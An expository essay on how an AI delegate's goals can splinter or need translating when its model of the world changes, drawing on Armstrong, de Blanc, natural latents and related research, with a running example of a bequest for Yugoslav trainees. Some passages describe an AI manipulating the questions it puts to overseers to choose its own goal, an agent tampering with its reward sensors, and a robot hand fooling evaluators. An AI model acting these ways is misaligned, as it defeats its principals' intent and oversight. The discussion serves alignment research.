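Suppose the engineer's fund can train 30 people a year and the trustee gives the three tests equal weight. Ten applicants pass every test. Another 20 pass only the passport test, 20 only the birthplace test and 20 only the residence test. On any one reading, the trustee could fill all 30 places with qualified people, so each Vᵢ is 30. When the readings are averaged, the ten who pass every test count for 1 each and the 20 people in the remaining places count for a third each, so V is about 16.7 and D about 13.3. If 30 applicants passed every test, D would be zero, even though "citizens of Yugoslavia" would still have the same three readings.

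When D is large, Armstrong thinks the delegate should become more cautious. Averaging the scores is not enough, because the average is the same however the trustee distributes the last 20 places, even if they all go to passport holders. A more cautious rule is to maximise the lowest score on any reading, or a smoothed version of it. Another is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the scores. If one group gets all 20 places, that sum is ln 30 + ln 10 + ln 10, or about 8.0. Dividing them 7, 7 and 6 gives ln 17 + ln 17 + ln 16, or about 8.4, so under this rule the trustee would divide them.

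This kind of compromise fails when the readings are opposed. If the Croatian communist had left money to strengthen "my country", a trustee who split it between the two sides in the autumn of 1991 would have helped fund both armies in the same war. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong concedes that cautious mixtures don't really work for strictly antagonistic values.

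Another response is to ask for guidance, as the engineer's trustee could ask a court. Ideally, the question distinguishes between well-supported readings that are hard to satisfy together. *Reward splintering for AI design* warns that an AI able to predict the answers can choose its own goal by choosing the question. Trustees can do this too. A judge might well answer yes to "May we help young people in the engineer's old region learn a technical trade?" and no to "May we pay people who were never citizens of Yugoslavia?", though both are honest questions about the student in Skopje. The post suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could eventually get any answer it wanted with questions that pass as honest.

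Armstrong told AXRP that asking a human is only a stopgap, and that getting the right reading onto the list of candidates may be harder than choosing it from the list. None of the trustee's three tests picks out the young people who would have been Yugoslav citizens if the country had survived, though that reading may be the closest to what the engineer had in mind. No measure of disagreement among the three tests would reveal that this fourth reading was missing.

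The delegate can also avoid ambiguous situations. As long as enough applicants pass every test, the trustee can pay only those. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends particular caution when the delegate's own actions separate features that used to occur together. An AI that learned to enforce the law while the law was fixed might later become powerful enough to change it. The engineer's trustees couldn't have kept Yugoslavia together, but a trustee who also sat on the technical school's board could have voted against the merger.

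### Experiments with features that always go together

Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked, tested part of this idea in 2022 on image classifiers that are now long out of date. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a set of pictures of faces with words printed across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face carried the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face the word "SAD", so the labels could have referred to either the faces or the words. The program also received unlabelled pictures, including some where the face and the word conflicted. It had to produce two classifiers, one for each reading. A person could then choose between them by labelling a single conflicting picture.

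A program that needs fewer conflicting pictures can notice a split sooner. When 10% of the unlabelled pictures were conflicting, the company's method scored 0.925, while mostly random behaviour could score 0.75. The method averaged 0.903 when the share of conflicting pictures ranged from 0% to 30%. An earlier method, DivDis, tended to work best when about half the pictures conflicted.

The designers made the task easier by deciding in advance that there were two readings. Armstrong described to AXRP a related test using pictures of one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a program could sort the pictures by any curve of either digit. Which of these hundreds of features are worth separating depends on which ones would sort the unlabelled pictures differently. Similarly, a trustee in 1985 could not have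 listed the readings that would matter later, but could have learned from later applicants' files which tests had begun to give different results.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave nine language models a similar test. Each model was shown a record of someone's choices between AI assistants. The person might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is just and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the person would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is just. On average, the models predicted the choice that matched the moral value 30% of the time and the choice that matched the style the other 70%. Every model matched the value less than half the time. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average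 to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. The record also fitted both readings perfectly, so following the style wasn't strictly a mistake. The test's format is more worrying for a delegate, because the models could answer only "Option A" or "Option B". They couldn't reply that the record supported both, so the benchmark measures which reading a model chooses but not whether it can notice that there are two.

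Noticing that a goal has several readings also depends on how someone describes the case. In an old story, Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In 2026 Armstrong gave the language model Claude a version in which a man grabs "one of his fellows", who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and denies that this fellow is human. Claude identified the story but still said the fellow was human, without considering that he might be the chicken. This was a single, deliberately misleading prompt, but a file that lists only passports could mislead a trustee in much the same way. The problem is still open, and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists a small research team, modest computing resources and grants or investment among the things needed to work on it.

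### Who decides what is natural?

Armstrong's definition depends on the words "natural" and "simple", but he doesn't define either exactly. He needs them to exclude goals such as "count every red object except the next one", which fits all the old cases. Without such a restriction, every goal would splinter whenever anything new happened. But what counts as simple depends on which features the model starts with. If the application form has one box for "citizen of a former Yugoslav republic", the passport reading will look simpler than if the form asked about each republic separately.

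Filan pressed this point on AXRP using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer nearly every day. People have only ever wanted things while the blockchain was shorter than it will be tomorrow, so a person's past behaviour fits both "wants a high bank balance" and "wants a high bank balance until the blockchain reaches tomorrow's length, and a low one after that". Armstrong replied that the second reading is more complicated, that people reject such reversals when asked, and that strange readings tend to cancel out because each has a counterpart that errs the opposite way. Filan answered that if a value and its exact opposite cancel out, nothing is left to want. Armstrong then compared this to the general problem of induction, where people also have to assume that some patterns are more likely to continue than others.

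Filan seems to have the stronger argument if the aim is a formula that a machine could apply. The objection matters less for human trustees, none of whom would propose making eligibility depend on the blockchain. But the trustees' sense of what is natural may still be partisan, as it could easily have been in the dispute over whether the smaller Yugoslavia of the 1990s was the same country as before.

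Another objection is that Armstrong's term, splintering, covers two kinds of event. Franklin and colleagues define it as a change in the environment, and in their example surgeons changed what happens after a heart stops. In the gas example, only the physicists' model changed. Detecting the first kind requires monitoring the world, while detecting the second requires checking the goal whenever the model is revised. Armstrong treats the two as ends of a continuum that runs from a repainted car to a new theory of physics. That seems reasonable once the readings have diverged, since the delegate has to choose among them either way.

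This test works less well for mistaken categories such as phrenology. Henderson would have counted every sound phrenological lecture of the 1830s as a success, and a refactoring of his goal has to match all of those verdicts, so it preserves the mistake. His trustees needed a reason to overrule some of the verdicts, which the test can't provide because it takes them as fixed.

### Missing detail and missing answers

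Armstrong separates preferences that people hold but haven't stated in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More information helps with the first kind but isn't enough for the second, where the delegate also has to find some way to resolve the ambiguity.

The engineer may well have had a view about the Yugoslav in the Stuttgart factory and never written it down. A letter or a record of earlier gifts could reveal it, so the trustee has good reason to pay someone to look. But the engineer may have had no view about the student born in Berlin to Bosnian parents, who is a citizen of a country that did not yet exist. If someone had described that case in 1985, the engineer's answer might have depended on whether the description began with the family's history or with the passport. Even hours of talking about politics probably would not have settled whether the Croatian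 communist put Croatia or Yugoslavia first.

A gap in a dead person's papers can look the same whether evidence of their preference is missing or the preference was never fully defined, so a trustee can waste much of the fund searching for an answer that never existed. One sign of an underdefined preference is that the evidence supports different answers depending on how the trustee frames the question, and continues to do so as more evidence turns up.

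An underdefined preference can still rule out some options. Armstrong told AXRP that most people have no settled view of how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that most answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or a world without people. The engineer may never have had a preference between the student in Berlin and the one in Malmö, but surely would not have wanted the trustee to spend the money on a new boardroom instead.

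## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Armstrong's test compares restatements of a goal, but someone has to produce them first. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a procedure that would produce one automatically from an old model of the world, a new model, and a goal stated in the old one. He imagined programmers running it for many possible models before switching an agent on, so that the agent would have a usable goal whichever model turned out to be right. De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an AI safety non-profit, and had discussed the ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009.

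### Two models and two maps

The procedure applies to finite state models. At each step the agent acts, the world enters one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and possible observations, and only the hidden states differ.

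Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so a new state may count as half one old state and half another. If U gives each old state a score, the translated goal gives each new state the average of the old scores, weighted by φ:

U₁ = U∘φ.

To choose φ, he adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse, and checks how well each model can reproduce the other. Starting from a new state, he uses φ to find the matching old states, forecasts the result of an action with the old model, and translates the forecast back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's forecast, and the same should hold in the other direction. The observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

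He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how badly a forecast q does when the true probabilities are p:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero for a perfect forecast. It grows as q gives less probability to what really happens, and it is infinite if q rules out something that can happen. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

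Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

This follows his prose. His printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which would leave it comparing matrices of different sizes.

### Four locations become five

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations.

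De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making changes that improved the total, a method called hill-climbing. Different runs ended at different maps. The best of ten gave this φ, where each column shows how far a new location counts as each old one:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
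| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fit is imperfect. In the new model, an agent that moves right from location 3 is certain to reach location 4. In the same forecast through the old model, φ maps new location 3 to old location 2 with probability 0.503, the move leads to old location 3, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new location 4 with probability 0.715. The product is about 0.36, so this forecast adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total. No pair of maps could bring the total to zero, because a model with four locations can't fully reproduce one with five.

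The goal "stand at the right end" gives the old locations scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying these by the table gives the new locations scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still aims for the right end. This is the only goal that de Blanc works out. The scores for "stand at the third location" change from 0, 0, 1 and 0 to 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent now does best at the fourth location, which is one step from the right wall, as the third used to be. If the principal meant the third location from the left wall, the agent has gone one step too far.

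The goal has also changed in another way. The agent can stand still only at the ends, so in the old corridor it could spend at most half its time at location 3, and it made no difference which neighbour it visited the rest of the time. In the new corridor, moving back and forth between locations 4 and 3 earns an average of 0.748 per step, while moving between 4 and 5 earns 0.5. The agent now has a reason to prefer the middle of the corridor, although the principal never gave it one.

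Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a test of whether a translated goal is still the same goal. They treat a goal's scores as its form and the preferences over behaviour that those scores produce as its meaning. Doubling every score changes the form but not the meaning. By this standard, "stand at the right end" kept its meaning, since the best behaviour in either corridor is to keep moving right, but "stand at the third location" didn't. The test works here because the agent has the same two actions before and after. A trustee would find it harder to use, because much of what the engineer's fund could do in 1985, such as paying for a place on a telegraphy course, may no longer be possible.

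### A goal with no counterpart

Suppose that no new location maps to old location 3, so that its row in the table is all zeros. "Stand at the third location" then gives every new location a score of zero, and every action scores the same. A dissolved goal therefore leaves the agent indifferent, but the agent doesn't necessarily stop acting. A trustee who was indifferent in this way, and still had a year's income to spend, would have no reason to prefer applying to a court over buying a boardroom table.

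De Blanc's formula would never choose a map that leaves location 3 without a counterpart. In the old model, moving right from location 2 always leads to location 3. If nothing mapped to location 3, the translated forecast would give that result a probability of zero. The divergence would then be infinite, and the formula would choose any map with a finite total instead. So the procedure finds some counterpart for every state that the old model treats as reachable, however poor the match.

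The agent wouldn't notice that the match was poor. If the translated scores were 0, 0, 0.001, 0 and 0, it would head for new location 3 just as it would if the score there were 1, because only the order of the scores affects which location is best. For a delegate, this seems worse than indifference. A trustee who finds that every option scores the same at least has a sign that the instruction has failed, whereas one with a forced match would keep spending with full confidence.

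An agent can also keep its old model despite new evidence. The reference article *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical machine built to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The designers know nothing about nuclear physics and let the machine consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When the machine sees evidence of nuclei, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. A trustee who reasoned this way would conclude that Yugoslavia still existed and that the newspapers were faking its break-up.

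The machine could ask its programmers, but if it believes that programmers are made of indivisible atoms, it may not be able to find any. The article also points out that restating a goal can involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Once the machine knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and the old goal doesn't cover this.

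### What the map leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. He built both corridors by hand. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors are replaced, which matters for any delegate that outlives its equipment. In a forum discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was too early to look for an algorithm when so many philosophical questions were unsettled. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer if the two distributions are swapped. This choice matters because it rules out unmatched states.

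A more serious limitation is that the procedure does not account for why the principal valued a state. Suppose the agent was meant to stand at the right end of the corridor to guard a door beside old location 4, and the newly discovered location lies beyond the door. The agent should now stand at new location 4, but under the map it stands at location 5, where there is only a blank wall. Neither model contains the door, so comparing their forecasts could not reveal the mistake. De Blanc mentions standing one step short of the end as a possible answer that stretches plausibility a bit, but it is the right answer if the agent is there to guard the door.

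More recent work on causal abstraction has a similar weakness. Researchers ask when a coarse causal model, say of the lobes of the brain, faithfully summarises a finer one of smaller regions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) scores a map between the two models by how closely intervening in the fine model and then translating the result matches translating first and then intervening. This is close to what de Blanc's transition terms do. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also treats an abstraction as faithful when the two routes agree.

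In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025), D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues learn such maps from observations, without interventions, and also minimise a Kullback-Leibler divergence. They require that translating from coarse to fine and back loses nothing. Even so, the best map isn't unique. When the variables follow bell curves centred on zero, a map and its negative fit equally well, because reversing every sign leaves the spread of the data unchanged. This may be harmless for prediction, but an agent told to raise some quantity in the coarse model might lower it in the fine one.

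One way to bring the principal's reason back in is to use it to choose the map. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a robot a fixed goal and a map from new states to old ones, as de Blanc does, but a language model picks the map after guessing what the person was trying to achieve. The model compares demonstrations the person preferred with ones they didn't, and writes down a reason that would explain the difference. It then matches each new object to an old one with the same role, or labels it a "distractor" if it has no role. If someone has shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush and the inferred reason is "pack art supplies", the model matches modelling clay to the paintbrush but labels a toothbrush a distractor, despite its similar name and shape. If the reason is "set aside painting supplies", the clay is a distractor too.

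In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. It was right more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or name, and more often than the same language model without an inferred reason. It led the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. The language model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the results probably understate what the approach can do.

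The engineer's trustee could do something similar by comparing the courses the engineer paid for while alive with those the engineer turned down. But the answer would depend on how broadly the trustee stated the engineer's reason for these choices. "Train people to operate communications equipment" leads to network engineering, while "help young people into a trade" could just as well lead to plumbing. Amin and colleagues report the same difficulty with the language model, whose guesses vary unpredictably in how abstract they are. Their system also has no way to abstain when it is uncertain.

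### Goals about percepts

These problems come from stating the goal in terms of hidden states. A programmer could instead state it in terms of percepts, the signals that reach the agent's sensors, since these stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, does this by trying to maximise the numbers arriving on a reward channel.

De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal only stands in for those effects. An agent that cares only about the signal may tamper with whatever produces it. Making the diamond machine want pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve its designers' problem, because it could then take over its own camera and show itself pictures. If the engineer had told the trustees to maximise the number of certificates headed "telegraph operator", they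 could still have followed the instruction after telegraphy ended, but they could have done so just by printing certificates.

The percepts that a posthumous instruction depends on may not be stable. The technical school that issued the certificates has merged, and its successor may use a different form. An AI delegate that moves to new models and new hardware over several decades would eventually lose the sensors its goal referred to.

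### One problem or several?

People rarely translate all their goals into a new model of the world. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still puts plates on it, and a doctor can use neuroscience findings about pain without defining pain in terms of particles. We mostly seem to keep our old categories and values, and consult the new theory when a particular question requires it. A trustee does the same by leaving "citizens of Yugoslavia" in the fund's rules and adding a note about which passports to accept.

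This has a clear advantage over de Blanc's procedure because nobody has to restate the whole goal at once. It works less well when new cases are very different from those the old categories were made for, and a series of patches can change the goal without anyone noticing, as happened with the clerk's shortened form. De Blanc recommends studying how people translate their own goals.

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that translating goals is a collection of problems that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest are those where a law connects the old term to the new one, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Pain is harder, because different brains can produce it in different ways and no single law covers them all. Changes like the one from Newton's physics to Einstein's are harder still, because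 an agent may need to understand both theories before it can say what has become of "mass".

In other cases the amount of detail stays the same and the setting changes. In Pärnpuu's version of the corridor, the agent learns that its corridor is one row of a grid, and that another row, which it can't reach, extends one square further to the right. "The right end" could now mean the end of the agent's own row or the end of the longer one. De Blanc's procedure would probably match both squares to the old right end, since each is the rightmost square in its row, and the agent would stay where it was.

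Social categories such as "person" also change because people change how they use them. A delegate has to study how people speak and behave, and decide whether to follow their usage. A machine that learned the word "person" in a slave-owning society would have learned it from people who used it to exclude slaves. Comparing two models' forecasts can't settle whether to follow such usage.

In the thesis, Pärnpuu also considers mistaken categories, imagining a medieval machine built to eradicate disease by killing witches. Because the machine measures its success by the amount of disease, it could eventually detect that killing witches does not reduce disease. Henderson's deed did not give his trustees a measure of success like this.

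This division seems useful for a delegate even if, as Pärnpuu allows, a single theory may one day cover all the cases. De Blanc's procedure suits changes in which most old states have close counterparts, and a trustee shouldn't expect it to determine who counts as a citizen.

### Translating features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, translate the features that a person cares about, where de Blanc translates whole states. They assume that a person scores a course of events ξ by adding up how strongly it has each feature, multiplied by how much the person likes that feature:

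G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩.

Here λ(ξ) lists the strengths of the person's features in a course of events ξ, and R lists their weights. An AI system has its own features, with strengths λ̂(ξ). A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that converts the system's feature strengths into the person's for every course of events, so that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ). If such a matrix exists, the system can express the person's goal exactly by giving its own features the weights ΨᵀR. For example, if a delegate counts Slovenian, Croatian and other trainees separately, and the engineer's "Yugoslav trainees" is their total, each separate count gets the weight the engineer gave to the total.

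The weights may have to come from the person's reactions, which depend on what the person believed was happening. In an earlier experiment that Lang and Forré describe, a robot hand sometimes hovered in front of a ball, and human evaluators gave it good marks because they thought it was holding the ball. Designers who know this can credit the marks to holding the ball rather than to hovering.

Unlike Armstrong's test, this offers some help with mistaken categories. Henderson approved of phrenological lectures because he believed they taught the truth about the brain. If that truth was what he cared about, his trustees could treat his approval as applying to teaching it, which would support the later spending on neurology.

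The method assumes too much for split concepts because it requires λ to give every feature a definite strength in every possible course of events, even if the person couldn't work out that strength. If the engineer's concept of a Yugoslav citizen didn't determine whether the student in Skopje was one, the trustee has nothing for Ψ to reproduce. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that retraining an AI system on new records of people's preferences doesn't solve this kind of problem when the records use the old vocabulary, and everything the engineer wrote uses the vocabulary of 1985 or earlier.

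## Which concepts carry over between accurate models

De Blanc's procedure finds some counterpart for every old state, however poor the match. A delegate would also want to know which concepts are certain to have a good counterpart in any other accurate model, including models nobody has built yet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. A latent is something in a model that an agent infers rather than observes, such as the bias of a die. Here, Alice could be a principal and Bob the delegate.

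### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls help to predict the next 500, because a run of sixes suggests that the die is loaded. But anyone who already knew the exact bias would learn nothing about the second half from the first. The bias mediates between the two halves, which means that they are independent once it is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

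Redundancy is a different property. If someone cuts a photograph of a bicycle into small patches and any one patch is enough to tell the bicycle's colour, the colour is redundant across the patches. Formally, some function of each observation gives the latent's value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent can have one property without the other. For example, two patches of the photograph may share the same evening light, so the colour doesn't explain everything they have in common.

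A natural latent has both properties, and the standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Two well-separated chunks of the gas each contain so many molecules that measuring either chunk gives the temperature very precisely. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk by studying those in the other.

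### What Alice can guarantee

According to the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. "A function of" means that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could calculate Alice's. Both latents must mediate between the observations, but Bob's may contain more information.

The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must account for everything the two chunks have in common, or it wouldn't mediate between them. If Alice can read the temperature from either chunk alone, the chunks have the temperature in common. Bob's latent must therefore contain the temperature, even if Bob has never heard of temperature and describes the gas in some other way.

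For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because once Bob knows all of X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about it. He may equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent also mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

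If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's. The proof doesn't give a method for this, and they still have to work out which words refer to natural latents and over which parts of the world. There may also be no natural latent to find, because many pairs of observations don't have one.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent fails to mediate by ε_med bits, and either observation alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

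ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about hers. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Before she starts, she thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair, so the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Someone who knew the coin's bias but hadn't seen the flips would therefore have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

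### Two registers

The same calculation works for an institutional category. In an invented example, two offices keep separate registers of the same 10,000 people. Each register marks half of them as citizens and half as non-citizens, and errors are equally common in both directions. If the registers disagree in a fraction d of cases, then knowing a person's entry in one leaves this much uncertainty about the other:

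H = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d).

| Share of cases in disagreement | People with conflicting entries | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 |

At 40%, the registers agree on 60% of the people, compared with the 50% expected if they had been filled in by tossing coins. A clerk who looks up a person's entry in one register removes only 0.03 bits of the uncertainty about that person's entry in the other.

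Now let Alice's concept be "citizen according to the first register", and let Bob have any latent that explains everything the two registers share. Once Bob knows the latent's value, he can learn nothing more about the first register from the second. His latent therefore leaves no more uncertainty about the first register than the second register does, which is 0.08 bits when 1% of entries conflict. The general bound is twice as large, but here the first register gives Alice's concept exactly, so only one redundancy error counts. When 40% of entries conflict, Bob's model can be perfectly accurate and still leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether Alice counts someone as a citizen.

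For "citizen of Yugoslavia", a passport list and a list of residents would have diverged in this way after 1985. To explain why some people are on both lists and others on only one, a model now needs birthplaces, dates of moving and several citizenship laws, which a yes or no on either list doesn't reveal. The concept has split, and a trustee can see this happening as the lists increasingly disagree.

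The trustee can't tell from the theorem how much disagreement is too much. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a forum post, points out that one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. For example, if even a few people are only on the first register and a few are only on the second, no fact about citizenship can be worked out with certainty from either register. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* connects this to an old result in information theory, that the two standard ways to define what two variables have in common give different answers.

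Registers can also agree without providing any evidence that the category still applies. If the second office copies its entries from the first, the registers will never conflict, even after the category has stopped fitting anybody. The trustee needs records that different people made in different ways.

### When the world has changed

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same observations, so it fits a delegate who has a better description of the same world. If the engineer had left money to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, a trustee who had since learned quantum mechanics would expect the same thermometer readings as before, and the concept of temperature would carry over. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem's conditions to check whether their concepts are likely to survive theories nobody has thought of yet, as long as the old theory correctly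 predicted the relevant observations.

Phrenologists didn't meet that condition. Two of them could have measured the same bump on a skull and on a plaster cast of it, so the concept of the bump's size carries over. But they also predicted people's characters from their bumps, and a delegate with a better theory would not make those predictions. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that "the organ of benevolence" carries over.

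The engineer's model of the world was accurate in 1985 but would make bad predictions now. For example, it would predict that a baby born in Skopje to local parents will one day hold a federal passport. No trustee expects this, so the theorem doesn't directly cover today's applicants. It may still cover the old ones, because the two agents need to agree only about the observations in question. The engineer and the trustee would expect the same entries in the passport list and electoral roll of 1985, so the trustee can recover who counted as a citizen then. This helps check readings against the original cases, but it doesn't settle the case of the student in Skopje, who is on neither list.

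The two observations can also come from different dates. Wentworth and Lorell describe a process that preserves one part of its state for a long time while scrambling the rest. The preserved part is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. For example, a person's file from 1985 and their file today both list a date and place of birth, but only the 1985 file lists federal citizenship. The trustee can therefore follow date and place of birth across the break-up, though the engineer may not have cared where people were born.

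Two agents with almost the same predictions can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives the example of a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty. The post partly fixes this by constructing the latents in a particular way, but describes the resulting guarantee as mediocre.

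One reader of the post wondered whether this was a defect, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up their subject. The same seems true of the bequest. A clerk who reads a short headline announcing that a country has broken up should stop treating its passport list and its list of residents as two records of the same thing. But this also means a trustee can't assume the old concepts are safe to use just because little new information has arrived.

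### Legal and social categories

The main examples in *Natural Latents* come from physics and games of chance, so whether legal categories are ever natural latents is a matter of judgement. In ordinary times some of them probably come close. Governments deliberately record citizenship redundantly, on passports, electoral rolls and conscription lists, and correct entries that conflict. If each record is reduced to a yes or no on citizenship, citizenship also explains most of the agreement between them. It doesn't explain the agreement between complete files, which also share a name, an address and a date of birth.

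The chunks of a gas have the same temperature because their molecules keep colliding and exchanging energy, whereas two registers agree because clerks keep them consistent. A parliament can quickly end that agreement, or a war can end it without anyone deciding to. A legal category is therefore likely to stop being a natural latent around the time a delegate first has to rely on it as one.

Looser social categories are harder still. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that concepts such as cars and trees will turn out to be more complicated structures built from several natural latents, and describes this as work in progress. "Telegraph operator" would presumably be such a structure too, because in 1985 it combined a skill, a type of machine and a paid job.

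A concept can also matter to the principal without leaving much trace in any record. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant objected that people often care about things that the usual sensors don't determine. The engineer may have wanted to help young people who felt they belonged to the place where the engineer grew up. If so, the passport list was a rough substitute for that sense of belonging, and even a perfect translation of "citizen" would preserve only the substitute.

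### Whether AI systems form the same concepts

Two minds may share a concept even when neither could have guaranteed it, and researchers can check for this in AI systems by looking inside them. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of the input. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data approach a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if one is trained on images and another on text. Wentworth and Lorell cite that work as evidence that different networks largely converge on the same internal concepts. Later results support part of this claim.

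In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated representations of text from one model to another without training on matched examples. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that read a molecule as a string of letters had representations significantly similar to those of models that read it as a 3D arrangement of atoms. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

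For images and text, the dispute is about how much the models share. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated a test from the original study. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, the test lists the ten pictures that an image model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. The average overlap was 13.5%, but it fell to 0.8% when they searched among 15 million pictures and captions. There, an image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matched it with another car of the same make. When they compared the nearest hundredth of the collection instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details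 differently.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. They estimated the chance score by shuffling the captions and then corrected for it. The correction reduced the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So more capable models seem to agree more about which things are near each other, but there was much less evidence that their representations as a whole were converging.

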